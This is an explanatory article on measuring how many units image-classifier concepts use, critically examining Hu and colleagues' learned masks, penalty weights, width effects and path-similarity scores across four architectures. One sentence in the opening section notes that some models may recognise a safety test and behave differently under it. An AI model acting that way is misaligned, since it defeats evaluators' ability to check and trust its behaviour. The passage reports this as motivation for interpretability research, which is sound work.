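# How many units a concept uses: unit usage rates and concept paths as measures of neural network interpretability

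## Units, concepts and layer width

The unit usage rate measures what share of a neural network layer's units are used for one concept, such as "dog" or "castle", averaged over many concepts. Hu, Ji and colleagues introduced the term in *Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) and used the measure to compare four image-classifying networks. They also used the concept feature path, which is the set of units that matter for one concept in every layer. They wanted to know whether some network designs are easier to understand than others, and whether the way the layers connect affects this. Other researchers also count the units a concept uses, but they give the measure other names and define "use" differently.

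Such comparisons are of interest because test scores do not show how a network reaches its answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of AI systems, point out that two models with identical inputs and outputs may compute radically different things, one relying on features that hold up in new situations and the other on brittle shortcuts. Some models may also recognise a safety test and behave differently under it. A network's design probably affects how easy it is to check from the inside. Barez and colleagues attribute the crowding of many concepts onto few units to architectures that permit it, and they describe newer designs that limit how many units can jointly support any one feature. A measure that ranked architectures by how readable they are would be useful, but it is much less clear that a count of units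 is such a measure.

### Neurons, channels and width

An image classifier is a stack of layers. The first layer takes in pixels, later layers take in the numbers that earlier ones produced, and the last gives a score for each class. In a fully connected layer, every neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight set during training, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is a single number called the neuron's activation.

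A convolutional layer applies filters, which are small blocks of weights, often covering 3 by 3 pixels. The layer slides each filter across the whole image and computes a weighted sum at each position. This produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map or channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A colour photograph has three channels (red, green and blue), and a convolutional layer turns them into as many new channels as it has filters.

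For a usage rate, a unit is one neuron or one channel. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word more broadly, for any single number that one can compute from the network's input. This includes neurons and channels, weighted combinations of neurons, and the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts (a second network, trained to split a layer's activity into separately meaningful parts). The narrow definition is practical because a layer has a definite number of neurons or channels to use as the rate's denominator, but no definite number of possible combinations of them.

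That denominator is the layer's width, the number of units in it, regardless of image size. For example, the first layer of the VGG networks described below outputs 64 maps of 224 by 224 positions each, over three million numbers in all, but its width is 64.

"Concept" is the least precisely defined of these terms. Barez and colleagues define it as a distinct, reusable piece of information that can be identified across different contexts, and they allow for concepts that a network represents but people have no name for. Studies that count units need a list of concepts, so in practice a concept is a category the researcher has chosen, such as a class label, an object part or a grammatical property. Hu and colleagues used the labels of their image collections. The choice of list affects the counts. If a unit responds to fur, and the list includes a hundred dog breeds but not "fur", the study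 counts the unit as one that a hundred dog concepts use.

### Four ways of connecting layers

The four networks in the 2020 comparison were VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet121 and DARTS-Net. They differ most visibly in the input each layer gets from earlier layers.

VGG is the simple case because each layer receives only the output of the one directly before it. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) built it by stacking layers of 3-by-3 filters. VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The convolutional layers start with 64 channels, and the number doubles each time the network shrinks the image, until it reaches 512. They have 4,224 channels in total, of which 3,072 are in the last six convolutional layers.

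Adding layers to a plain network stops improving it at some depth. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that a plain network of 34 layers had a slightly higher error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, than one of 18 layers (28.5% against 27.9%). Their ResNet adds a shortcut around each block of two or three layers, so that a block with input x outputs F(x) + x, where F(x) is what its layers compute. With shortcuts, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.0%.

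The addition matters for counting units because it merges each channel of the input with the same channel of the new result. If channel 7 has the value 0.5 at some position in the input and 0.2 in the new result, the next block receives 0.7, and the sum alone does not show how much came from each. The transformers behind today's language models also add each component's output to a running total in this way.

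DenseNet places each layer's new channels beside the existing ones (concatenation), so every layer in a block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016, *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example with a three-channel image and two convolutions that produce ten channels each. The first convolution receives 3 channels, the second receives 13, and the block outputs 23. Concatenation keeps the old and new channels separate, although later filters can mix them.

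This makes the width of a DenseNet layer hard to define. In the ImageNet versions, each layer adds only 32 channels, after an internal step that produces 128. By the end of the last block of DenseNet121, 1,024 channels have accumulated. A concept that uses 16 channels therefore uses half of a layer's own output, or 1.6% of the accumulated channels. ResNet50 has a milder form of the same problem because each block in its last stage contains layers of 512, 512 and 2,048 channels.

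An algorithm chose the connections in DARTS-Net. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, search for a small module, called a cell, which they stack to form a network. A cell consists of nodes, each holding a set of feature maps. Every possible link between two nodes starts as a blend of candidate operations: several kinds of convolution, pooling (which summarises neighbouring positions), passing the input on unchanged, and no connection. The search alternates between adjusting each candidate's share of the blend to reduce error on validation images and adjusting the ordinary weights to reduce error on training images. At the end, each node keeps its two strongest incoming links, with the strongest operation on each, and training starts again from scratch.

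Hu and colleagues group DARTS-Net with DenseNet as a network that concatenates. A DARTS-Net cell does concatenate the results of its four intermediate nodes to form its output, but each of those nodes adds its incoming results together, as a ResNet block does. Because DARTS-Net both adds and concatenates, and the four networks also differ in depth and width, comparing them does not cleanly separate the effects of adding and concatenating.

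### Two averages from one table

The ratio itself is simple. Suppose a layer has N units and a researcher asks about C concepts, and suppose it is settled how many units each concept uses. Call these numbers n₁, n₂ and so on up to n_C. Then

usage rate p = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_C) / (C × N),

that is, the average number of units per concept divided by the width of the layer.

If three concepts use 64, 96 and 128 units, they use 96 on average. In a layer of 512 units, the width of VGG16's last convolutional layers, the usage rate is 96/512, or 18.75%. In a layer of 2,048 units, the widest in ResNet50, it is 4.7%. The concepts use the same number of units in both layers, but the rate in the wider layer is a quarter as high.

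Whether to divide by the width depends on how the number of units a concept uses grows with width. If a network spreads each concept over more units whenever it has more of them, the raw count favours narrow layers and the rate is the fairer measure. If a concept needs about a hundred units wherever it appears, differences in the rate merely reflect differences in width. The rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so a comparison of architectures needs the raw counts too.

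The usage rate measures how many units a concept uses, not how many concepts each unit serves. A concept with a low usage rate may therefore share its few units with other concepts, though it is easy to assume that it doesn't.

The two are connected, and a table makes the connection plain. Give each concept a row and each unit a column, and put a tick wherever the concept uses the unit. The ticks in a row show how many units that concept uses. The ticks in a column show how many concepts that unit serves. Adding up the rows and adding up the columns must give the same total. From the rows, the total is C × (pN), because the average concept uses pN units. Dividing by the N columns gives the average number of concepts per unit:

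concepts per unit = p × C.

With 1,000 classes and a usage rate of 10%, which most people would consider low, the average unit serves 100 classes. The units are then far from selective, if selectivity means that a unit responds to one concept rather than many. With five concepts and a rate of 20%, the average unit serves exactly one concept, so every unit could be perfectly selective. The layer with the higher rate is more selective because there are fewer concepts.

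For 1,000 classes the average falls to one concept per unit only at a rate of 0.1%. In a layer of 512 units that would be about half a unit per class, which is impossible if every class uses at least one. Some sharing is then a matter of arithmetic, whatever the architecture. (Superposition, the representation of more concepts than there are units by patterns that share units, is the usual name for how a network might manage it.)

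Layers with the same average of 100 classes per unit can still be organized very differently. In a layer of 500 units where each of 1,000 classes uses 50, the usage rate is 10%. All the classes might use the same 50 units, leaving the other 450 unused by any of them. The classes might instead fall into ten families of 100, with dogs in one and vehicles in another, and each family might have its own 50 units. Or each class might use 50 units drawn more or less at random. The usage rate is 10% in all three cases, but a person trying to understand the network would find the second layer far more orderly than the others.

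### What it takes to "use" a unit

So far the ticks have come from nowhere. Somebody has to decide when a concept uses a unit, and researchers have gone about it in five main ways:

- A mask keeps the unit. An algorithm learns a list of zeros and ones that switches off as many units as it can while the network's behaviour on images of the concept stays nearly the same. Whatever remains on counts as used. This is the rule behind the 2020 usage rate.
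- The unit matches labels. The places in an image where the unit is strongly active coincide, to a set degree, with the places that people have marked as showing the concept.
- A probe can manage with the unit. A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to detect the concept from a layer's activations, and the used units are a subset that is enough for it to succeed.
- Removal does harm. The researcher sets the unit to zero and sees whether the network gets worse at the concept.
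- The unit is active. It exceeds some threshold when the input contains the concept.

These measures can disagree about the same unit. Suppose two units do identical work for "dog", and either is enough on its own. Both are active on dogs, so a measure based on activity counts both. Removing one does no harm, so a test that removes units one at a time counts neither. A mask that has to keep as few units as possible will probably keep one. The usage rate of this pair in the same network is therefore 100%, 0% or 50%, depending on the measure.

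The disagreement follows the difference between observing a network and intervening on it. Matching, probing and activity observe the network as it runs undisturbed, while masks and removal interfere with it. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction, pointing out that an ordinary probe can show that information is present in the activations, but only an intervention can show that the network uses it. They define a polysemantic neuron, one that stands for several concepts, using both kinds of evidence. The neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts, and changing its activation must alter the behaviour associated with each.

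Choosing one rule is still not enough, because most rules contain a threshold. Oikarinen and colleagues give a toy example with six pictures, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that is active on only the first three. One way to score the match between the unit and a concept is to divide the number of pictures that show the concept and activate the unit by the number that do at least one of these. "Pet" then scores 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33. If a match requires a score of at least 0.5, the unit matches "pet", "dog" and "animal". If the threshold is 0.7, it matches only "pet". A rule that requires only that the unit be active on most pictures of a concept also gives three matches, but they include "cat" instead of "animal".

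## The unit usage rate from learned masks

Learning a mask means searching for the units a network can do without. Researchers at Tsinghua University ran such searches for single images, and then for whole classes, before Hu and colleagues used one to calculate usage rates.

Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (2018), looked for the channels a trained network needs for a single image. They multiplied each channel by an adjustable number, called a gate, which started at 1 and could not go below 0. Gradient descent then adjusted the gates over 30 steps to lower a loss, while the network's weights stayed fixed. The loss is a measure of how far the output probabilities move from the original ones, plus 0.05 times the sum of the gates, which pushes the gates toward 0. The channels whose gates remain above 0 form the image's critical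 routing path. In VGG-16, the average path contains 13.51% of the channels, and the network restricted to it still gives the same top answer.

Wang, Hu and Su (2019), in *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*, learned one set of gates per ImageNet class. Their loss compares the gated network's score for that class with the full network's score, and again adds a penalty with a weight of 0.05. They trained each set on the class's 1,000 images and an equal number from other classes, so the gated network had to reject other objects as well as recognise its own. (In a related method, Li, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling*, trained a small module in each layer to pick filters for every input.)

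### How the 2020 algorithm learns a mask

In their 2020 preprint, Hu and colleagues used class labels as concepts. The labels were the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet and the 365 scene classes of Place365, a collection of photographs of places. The algorithm runs separately for each label in each network, using only images with that label. A run for "panda" in VGG16 assigns a zero or a one to each of the network's 4,224 convolutional channels.

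At the start, every unit gets a gate. Unit j in layer i has an adjustable number w, with a random starting value, and its gate is the sigmoid of that number:

g_ij = 1 / (1 + e^(−w_ij)).

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives a gate of 0.5, and a w of 3 gives 0.95. The gate multiplies the unit's activation, so a channel with a gate of 0.95 passes on its feature map at nearly full strength, and one with a gate of 0.05 passes on almost nothing.

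The algorithm then looks for gates that make a loss small on the images of the concept. In simplified notation the loss is

L = D_out + (D_1 + D_2 + … + D_n) + λ × (sum of all gates).

D_out is the distance between the gated network's output and the original output, and D_i is the corresponding distance for the activations of layer i. The last term is the sparsity penalty. The researcher fixes λ (lambda) in advance. Each fully open gate adds λ to the loss, so a gate stays open only if closing it would increase the distance terms by more than λ.

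Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting the w of every gate. The weights of the network itself stay frozen, so the algorithm can turn units down but cannot teach them anything new. When it finishes, a cut at 0.5 turns each gate into an entry of the mask:

m_ij = 1 if g_ij > 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

The concept path for "panda" consists of the units with a 1 across all layers. A layer's usage rate is its number of ones, averaged over all the masks and divided by the layer's width.

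The cut discards a lot of information. A gate of 0.51 becomes 1 and a gate of 0.49 becomes 0, although the two were practically equal during gradient descent. The remaining gates are not readjusted afterwards.

The loss includes the inner layers because the final output alone is too easy to reproduce. On a set of images that all show pandas, a gated network can match the output by always answering "panda". It could close nearly every gate in the early layers and leave open a few late channels whose constant values favour that answer. The mask would be very sparse, but it would have little to do with how the network recognises pandas. Two layers could also change in ways that cancel out, so that the output stays the same while earlier activations differ from the originals. The terms D_1 to D_n penalise both kinds of solution, because they compare the gated network's inner activations with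 the original ones. Wang and colleagues partly solved the same problem in 2019 by including images from other classes, which penalises a network that always gives one answer.

### Falling rates, and two ways to read them

Hu and colleagues found that usage rates generally fall from the first layers to the last on both image collections. Ranked roughly from highest to lowest overall rate, the networks are VGG16, DARTS-Net, DenseNet121 and ResNet50.

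The fall with depth fits the usual view that early layers of image classifiers detect edges and colours that almost any class needs, while later layers respond to particular objects. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a composite image of several animals. In the first four layers of VGG16, the panda path picks up edges and colours from all over the image. In layers 5 to 9, it responds to larger patterns, including a panda's eyes but also the head of a cock. It narrows down to the panda only in layers 10 to 13.

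However, some of the fall could be because later layers are wider. If a concept used exactly 50 channels in every layer of VGG16, its rate would still drop from 78% to 10%.

The order of the networks is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues regard ResNet50's low rate as a bad sign. They say the network compresses information about concepts into fewer units, and that a residual block entangles this information more severely than concatenation does because it adds its result to its input. Their interpretability score, a separate measure, ranks the four networks in the same order, with VGG16 as the most interpretable.

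But a low rate could equally be a good sign. If each concept needs only a few units, the network may assign units to concepts more selectively, and a person has fewer units to examine. Wang and colleagues took this view in 2018, when they wanted most gates close to zero and cited the common claim that sparse models are more interpretable than dense ones.

The arithmetic partly supports this second view. With the number of classes fixed, halving the usage rate also halves the number of classes that the average unit serves. So if every concept uses fewer units and the layer is as wide as before, units are less crowded on average, although "compressed into fewer units" suggests the opposite. Hu and colleagues could still be right if nearly all the concepts in ResNet50 use the same few units and leave the rest of the layer idle. That depends on how much the concepts' units overlap, which the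 usage rate does not measure.

Within VGG16, the unit usage rate is lowest in the last layers, where they say the network has picked out the patterns that belong to one class. But when they compare networks, they take a low rate to mean that concepts are entangled. Both could be true, but then you can't tell from the rate alone which is happening. A higher rate also can't always be better, since a network in which every concept used every unit would have a rate of 100% and no separation between concepts.

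### What the penalty weight does to the rate

The order of the networks may partly reflect how Hu and colleagues set up the comparison, because they did not use the same λ for every network. On ImageNet they set λ by hand to 6 for VGG16, 0.3 for DARTS-Net, 0.08 for DenseNet121 and 0.03 for ResNet50. The penalty for an open gate was therefore 200 times as high in VGG16 as in ResNet50. The learning rate, which controls how far each step of gradient descent moves the gates, also differed between networks.

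A simplified case with a single gate shows what λ does. Suppose that closing the gate completely would add an amount a to the distance terms of the loss, and that closing it partway adds a(1 − g)². The gate settles where a(1 − g)² + λg is smallest, which is at

g = 1 − λ/(2a).

This is above 0.5 exactly when a is greater than λ. So a unit counts as used if removing it would increase the loss by more than λ, and the usage rate is the share of units that count as used.

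In a hypothetical layer of 100 units, removing any one of the 10 most important units raises the loss by 10, removing any one of the next 30 raises it by 1, and removing any one of the other 60 raises it by 0.1. The usage rate is 10% with λ = 5, 40% with λ = 0.8, and 100% with λ = 0.05, even though the network and the concept are the same in all three cases.

Using a single λ for all four networks would not have been fair either, because the distance terms depend on how large a network's activations are, and this varies a lot. ResNet50 and DenseNet121 rescale their activations at every layer (batch normalization), whereas VGG16 in its original design doesn't. If the distance is a squared difference, activations ten times as large make the distance a hundred times as large. In the invented layer, λ = 5 would then keep every unit instead of a tenth of them.

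When λ differs between networks, their masks may not be equally strict, so a usage rate of 40% in one network and 20% in another may reflect only a difference in strictness. One could choose λ separately for each network so that all the gated networks reproduce their originals equally well, and then compare the counts. One could also vary λ over a wide range in each network and see whether the order of the networks changes.

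The evidence doesn't establish that the choice of λ produced the ranking. A higher λ closes more gates, so if the distances were on the same scale in every network, the networks with a higher λ should have lower usage rates. On ImageNet, the usage rate instead rises with λ across the four networks, and VGG16, with a λ of 6, has the highest rate. But the distances are very probably on different scales, and without knowing how they compare, we can't tell whether 6 was a severe or a mild penalty for VGG16.

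Comparisons between the two image collections have the same weakness. For DenseNet121, λ was 0.08 on ImageNet and 0.02 on Place365, while for VGG16 it was 6 on both. If DenseNet121 uses more units for scenes than for objects, that could be because scenes need more units or because the penalty on open gates was a quarter as large.

### What width does to the rate

The penalty sums the gates of all units without dividing by the layer's width, which puts wide layers at a disadvantage even when λ is the same.

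The invented layer shows why. With λ = 0.8, its usage rate was 40%. If we replace each unit with two units that each do half of its work, the layer has 200 units and computes exactly the same thing. But keeping one piece of work now requires two open gates, which carry a penalty of 2λ, or 1.6. The mask still keeps the work worth 10, which exceeds this penalty, but drops the work worth 1. It keeps 20 of the 200 units, so the usage rate falls from 40% to 10%.

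Dividing the penalty by the width would remove this effect, since each gate in the wider layer would then add half as much to the penalty. Halving λ for the wider layer would do the same, so a researcher who sets λ by hand may correct for width unintentionally, or may overcorrect. The effect's strength in real networks also depends on the distance terms. If the activation distances also add up over units, they grow with the width and offset some of the effect. The output distance doesn't grow, because all the ImageNet networks have the same 1,000 outputs.

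This matters because ResNet50 is much wider than VGG16 at the points where the gates probably sit. The plots in the 2021 version of the paper show 13 layers for VGG16 and 17 for ResNet50, which is consistent with having one set of gates on ResNet50's first layer and one on the output of each of its 16 blocks. The block outputs have between 256 and 2,048 channels. With this placement, ResNet50 would have 15,168 gates and VGG16 would have 4,224.

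Wang and colleagues' 2018 study is useful for comparing networks because it used the same penalty weight, 0.05, for all of them. The distance in their loss compares only output probabilities, so the size of the inner activations doesn't affect it directly. In the supplement, they report that the average path contains 12.02% of the gated channels in ResNet-50, 13.51% in VGG-16, and 22.43% in AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers. ResNet-50 again comes out below VGG-16, but only by 1.5 percentage points, while the paths within either network vary by about 4 points. Their penalty, too, adds up gates without dividing by width, so even this small gap could come from ResNet-50's greater width.

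ResNet-50 uses "fewer units" than VGG-16 only if the phrase means a smaller share of units, not a smaller number. Wang and colleagues put gates on the 16 block outputs of ResNet-50, which have 15,104 channels in total, so an average path contains about 1,800 of them. An average path in VGG-16 contains about 570. ResNet-50's figure counts some channels repeatedly, because each block adds to the same running total as the one before.

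They also tried a cruder method with no penalty weight. It ranks the channels by how strongly they respond to the image, then repeatedly removes the weakest 2% of those remaining until the network's top answer changes. This left 88.77% of the channels in VGG-16 and 72.32% in ResNet-50. The result supports Hu and colleagues' finding that VGG-16 uses a larger share of its channels than ResNet-50, here by more than 16 points. But the measure depends heavily on the search method. With the same network, the same images and the same requirement that the top answer not change, the share of channels "used" in VGG-16 was 13.5% or 89%, depending on how the researchers searched for it.

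These figures are for single images, while Hu and colleagues' rates are for classes, so the figures can't confirm or refute the 2020 ranking. They make it plausible that ResNet-50 uses a smaller share of its channels than VGG-16, but they don't show how much smaller, or whether the way the layers connect is the reason. AlexNet and VGG-16 both connect their layers without shortcuts, yet under the learned gates they differ by 9 points, six times the difference between VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

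### The 2021 objective

For the conference version, Hu and colleagues replaced the loss with one based on the information bottleneck. This is a principle from information theory that describes a good representation as one that keeps what is relevant to a task and throws away the rest. It relies on mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reduces one's uncertainty about b. For each inner layer they start from

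L_i = β × I(r_{i−1}; r̃_i) − I(r_i; r̃_i),

where r_{i−1} is the activity of the previous layer, r_i is the original activity of layer i, and r̃_i is its activity after gating. The first term penalises information that the gated layer takes in from the layer before, and the second rewards it for staying informative about its own original activity. The weight β (beta) sets the balance between them, as λ did before.

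Mutual information is hard to calculate in a large network, so they derive an upper bound on this loss and minimise the bound. The derivation assumes that activations follow bell curves and adds random noise to the gates, which they afterwards set to zero. What remains for a unit with activation r and gate μ is simple:

β(μr)² + (r − μr)².

The last layer has its own term, which rewards a high score for the correct class. The gates still start at random values and pass through a sigmoid, and the threshold is still 0.5.

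This version solves part of the problem. Both terms contain r², so if a network's activations are ten times as large, both terms grow a hundredfold and their balance stays the same. Both are also sums over units, so a wider layer doesn't shift the balance either. But the term for the correct class doesn't grow with them, so scale and width can still affect the result.

The formula also has an odd consequence. Taken alone, the expression for one unit is smallest at

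μ = 1/(1 + β),

and r has dropped out. The inner-layer terms therefore pull the gate of every active unit towards the same value, however important the unit is for the concept. If β is below 1, that value lies above the cut and these terms favour keeping everything. If β is above 1, they favour removing everything. Any differences between units have to come from the term for the correct class, from the effect of one layer's gates on later layers, or from the random starting values.

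The values that Hu and colleagues chose lie on both sides of 1. In the supplement, Hu and colleagues give these weights:

| Network | λ (2020), ImageNet | λ (2020), Place365 | β (2021), ImageNet | β (2021), Place365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| DARTS-Net | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| ResNet50 | 0.03 | 0.023 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

On ImageNet, the inner-layer terms pull the gates towards 0.18 in VGG16, 0.69 in DARTS-Net and 0.98 in the other two networks, so they work against keeping units only in VGG16. VGG16 still kept units, so the other influences must be strong. But a count of units under this objective would compare a network in which these terms favour dropping units with three in which they favour keeping them.

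The method also cannot learn a gate for a unit that stays silent on every image of a concept. When r = 0, changing the gate affects neither the inner-layer terms nor the term for the correct class, so gradient descent leaves the gate at its random starting value. If those values are as often above 0.5 as below, half of the silent units count as used. The 2020 penalty avoided this problem because it applied to every open gate, whether or not the unit was active.

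Hu and colleagues now use the elbow method to choose the weight β, rather than setting it purely by hand. For each network, they tried ten values of β and plotted the loss from the first term (regularization) against the loss from the second (reconstruction). Such a curve typically has a bend, past which a small reduction in one loss comes with a large increase in the other. They chose the value of β that balanced the two losses well.

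Choosing β at the elbow is more systematic than picking λ, but it only finds a reasonable compromise within one network and doesn't make the compromises equal across networks. On ImageNet, the β chosen for VGG16 is 225 times the one for ResNet50, a slightly larger ratio than for λ. Hu and colleagues tried values from 3.0 to 7.5 for VGG16 and from 0.010 to 0.055 for ResNet50, so the ranges didn't overlap. Over those ranges, the reconstruction loss on ImageNet was above 0.2 in VGG16 and below 0.07 in ResNet50. If the two losses are on the same scale, VGG16's gated activations were further from the originals at every setting. Otherwise, neither the losses nor the strictness of the masks can be compared.

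They also chose β using only the first 5% of the labels, which in ImageNet's standard order are 50 classes of fish, birds, amphibians and reptiles. A weight that suits those classes may be too strict or too lenient for vehicles and furniture, which would affect the counts for individual classes and possibly the averages.

Hu and colleagues don't report a usage rate in the 2021 text, where they use the masks for other purposes, such as measuring how similar the paths of different classes are. So no published result shows whether the order VGG16, DARTS-Net, DenseNet121, ResNet50 holds under the new objective. It should not be hard to find out. The example on their code page sets β = 4.5 for VGG16 as a command-line option, and anyone with the two image collections could rerun the search at other values and count the 1s in the resulting masks.

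## How far the paths of different concepts overlap

The usage rate in the earlier 500-unit layer is 10% whether all classes use the same 50 units, each of ten families has its own 50, or each class uses 50 at random. Comparing pairs of classes distinguishes these cases.

For two concepts in one layer, the usual measure is the Jaccard coefficient:

similarity = (number of units both concepts use) / (number of units at least one of them uses).

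The similarity of two concepts is 1 if they use exactly the same units and 0 if they share none. In the first version of the layer, every pair of classes has a similarity of 1. In the second, pairs from the same family have a similarity of 1, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. In the third, a typical pair shares 5 of the 95 units that either class uses, which gives a similarity of about 0.05.

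Path similarity is the average of this coefficient over all layers. Every layer has the same weight, so the first layer of VGG16, with 64 channels, counts as much as the last, with 512.

The coefficient is sensitive to differences in path size. *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (2019) used it to compare the paths of classes, counting the connections between units rather than the units themselves. But a class's path is far larger than a single image's, so the coefficient for the two is close to 0 even when the class's path contains the image's whole path. (With 5,000 connections in one and 100 in the other, it can't exceed 0.02.) For images, the paper therefore measured what share of the image's path belongs to the path of the predicted class. This share was almost always 1 for normal images and mostly lower for adversarial ones, which are altered to fool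 the network. Two class paths differ less in size, but if one concept uses twice as many units as another, their coefficient is still at most 0.5.

### The 2020 interpretability score

In their 2020 preprint, Hu and colleagues summarised the path similarities of all pairs of concepts in a network by their variance, which is the average squared distance of a pair's similarity from the mean. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, and the 365 classes of Place365 form 66,430. The researchers weighted the variance by the accuracy of the paths, which is how often the network still recognises a concept when only the units on that concept's path are switched on. Without this weight, a network could score well with paths that differ a lot but don't let it recognise the concepts.

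The score is based on the hypothesis that a network is more interpretable if it separates similar concepts from dissimilar ones more clearly. In such a network, two breeds of dog would share many units, while a dog and a castle would share few. The similarities would therefore have a large variance.

The score works as it should in the invented layer, where it is by far the highest for the arrangement a person would find most orderly. The variance is 0 if all classes use the same 50 units, about 0.0005 if each uses a random set, and about 0.09 if the classes fall into ten families.

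Among the four real networks, VGG16 came first and ResNet50 last, with DARTS-Net and DenseNet121 in between. Hu and colleagues took this as a ranking by interpretability, but they assumed the hypothesis without testing it on people. They could have tested, for example, whether people who have seen the concept paths predict VGG16's answers better than ResNet50's. The hypothesis could fail, because a network might keep dogs and vehicles apart with units whose activity nobody can make sense of.

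The hypothesis is about which concepts overlap, but the score, a variance, depends only on how much the overlaps differ. A network in which "beagle" shares most of its units with "castle" and hardly any with "basset hound" could have the same variance as a network in which the reverse is true. To measure what the hypothesis describes, one has to determine how similar the concepts are from a separate source and check whether similar concepts share more units.

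Hu and colleagues did something like this on a small scale, clustering 30 hand-picked classes in six groups by the similarity of their paths. This is about the easiest test possible, because the groups were chosen in advance and 30 classes form only 435 pairs. The heatmaps are also hard to compare between networks, because their values run from −0.5 to 1 after normalisation, whereas a Jaccard coefficient can't be negative. The colours can show which pairs overlap more than others in the same network, but not how much any pair overlaps.

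### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two concepts can share many units without being related. Ecologists have the same problem when they compare where species live. Two bird species that live on nearly every island of an archipelago will often occur together, even if neither affects the other.

Suppose each of two concepts uses a share p of a layer's units, chosen at random. A given unit belongs to both concepts with probability p × p. It belongs to neither with probability (1 − p)², so it belongs to at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². The expected similarity is the ratio of the two:

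p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p).

The expected value is 0.05 at a usage rate of 10%, 0.33 at 50% and 0.82 at 90%. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) prove in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* that for two rates p and q, which may differ, the expected value is pq / (p + q − pq).

In a layer of 512 units, suppose two concepts use 256 units each and share 171. Together they use 256 + 256 − 171 = 341 different units, so their similarity is 171/341, or 0.50. If their units were chosen at random, they would share about 128 and have a similarity of 0.33, so most of the 0.50 is what one would expect of two unrelated concepts.

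Chance does not explain the rest of the overlap, though. Two random sets of 256 units would share between about 117 and 139 units 95% of the time, far below the observed 171.

Chung and colleagues correct for chance by subtracting the expected similarity from the observed one, which leaves 0.17 here. One can also divide by the largest difference possible, so that complete overlap always comes out as 1:

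corrected similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

In the example, this is (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.25, so the overlap between the two concepts' paths is a quarter of the way from chance level to complete overlap.

Kuncheva proposed a similar correction in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* for algorithms that select a few input features from many, based on the number of features that two selections share. The corrected value depends on which measure of overlap we correct. If we apply the same formula to the number of shared units instead of the Jaccard coefficient, the example gives (171 − 128) / (256 − 128), or 0.34. Either version would work for comparing networks, as long as we use the same one throughout.

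Kuncheva wanted to know whether repeated runs of an algorithm select the same features, since large discrepancies are a sign that something is wrong with the selection. Concept paths could be checked the same way. Their gates start at random values, so two searches for "panda" in the same network may well end with different masks. If two panda paths had a similarity of only 0.6, then a similarity of 0.57 between "panda" and "tabby" would be close to the highest we could expect for two different concepts. Hu and colleagues don't report a comparison of repeated searches for the same concept in the 2021 paper, so it is unclear how much of the difference between two concepts' paths comes from the concepts.

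Random masks are also a rather weak baseline, because the correction removes the overlap that follows from the number of units used but not the overlap that arises when some units are useful for every class. Edge detectors may be such units, while other units may be useful for no class. In the first version of the 500-unit layer, all the classes use the same 50 units, so the corrected similarity is 1 for every pair, regardless of which concepts are alike.

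### What usage rate and width do to the variance

A high usage rate raises the similarities between concepts and also compresses them, because unrelated concepts already overlap so much that related ones can't overlap much more. This compression reduces the variance used in the 2020 score, whereas shifting all similarities by the same amount would not change it.

Suppose that in every layer unrelated concepts overlap as much as chance predicts, and that related ones are a quarter of the way from there to complete overlap, as in the example. The raw similarities are then:

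| Usage rate | Unrelated concepts | Related concepts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.053 | 0.289 | 0.237 |
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 90% | 0.818 | 0.864 | 0.045 |
| 95% | 0.905 | 0.929 | 0.024 |

The difference is about five times as large at a usage rate of 10% as at 90%. The variance would be about 27 times as large, because it squares differences, even though the concepts are equally well separated on the corrected measure. The usage rate also depends on the weight of the sparsity penalty, which differed between the networks.

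Unequal usage rates also add variance to the similarities between classes. In a layer where half the classes each use a random 30% of the units and the other half each use a random 60%, two classes from the first half will have a similarity of about 0.18, two from the second half about 0.43, and a mixed pair 0.25. These similarities differ only because some classes have larger masks than others. A network that needs more units for some classes than for others therefore gets a higher score, whether or not it separates similar concepts from dissimilar ones.

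Width matters because similarities fluctuate more in narrow layers, in the same way that the share of heads varies more in 10 coin tosses than in 1,000. Following the derivation by Chung and colleagues, the variance for two random masks in a layer of N units is about

2(1 − p) / ((2 − p)³ × N).

The paper's printed formula has an extra factor that its derivation doesn't produce. At a usage rate of 50%, the similarity between two paths typically differs from 0.33 by about 0.07 in a layer of 64 units, 0.024 in a layer of 512 and 0.012 in a layer of 2,048.

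Averaging over layers reduces these fluctuations but does not remove the differences between networks. If every mask in VGG16 and ResNet50 were random with a usage rate of 50%, and ResNet50's gates were placed as assumed before, the variance of path similarity would be almost three times as high in VGG16. VGG16 would then appear more interpretable, even though neither network had any structure to interpret.

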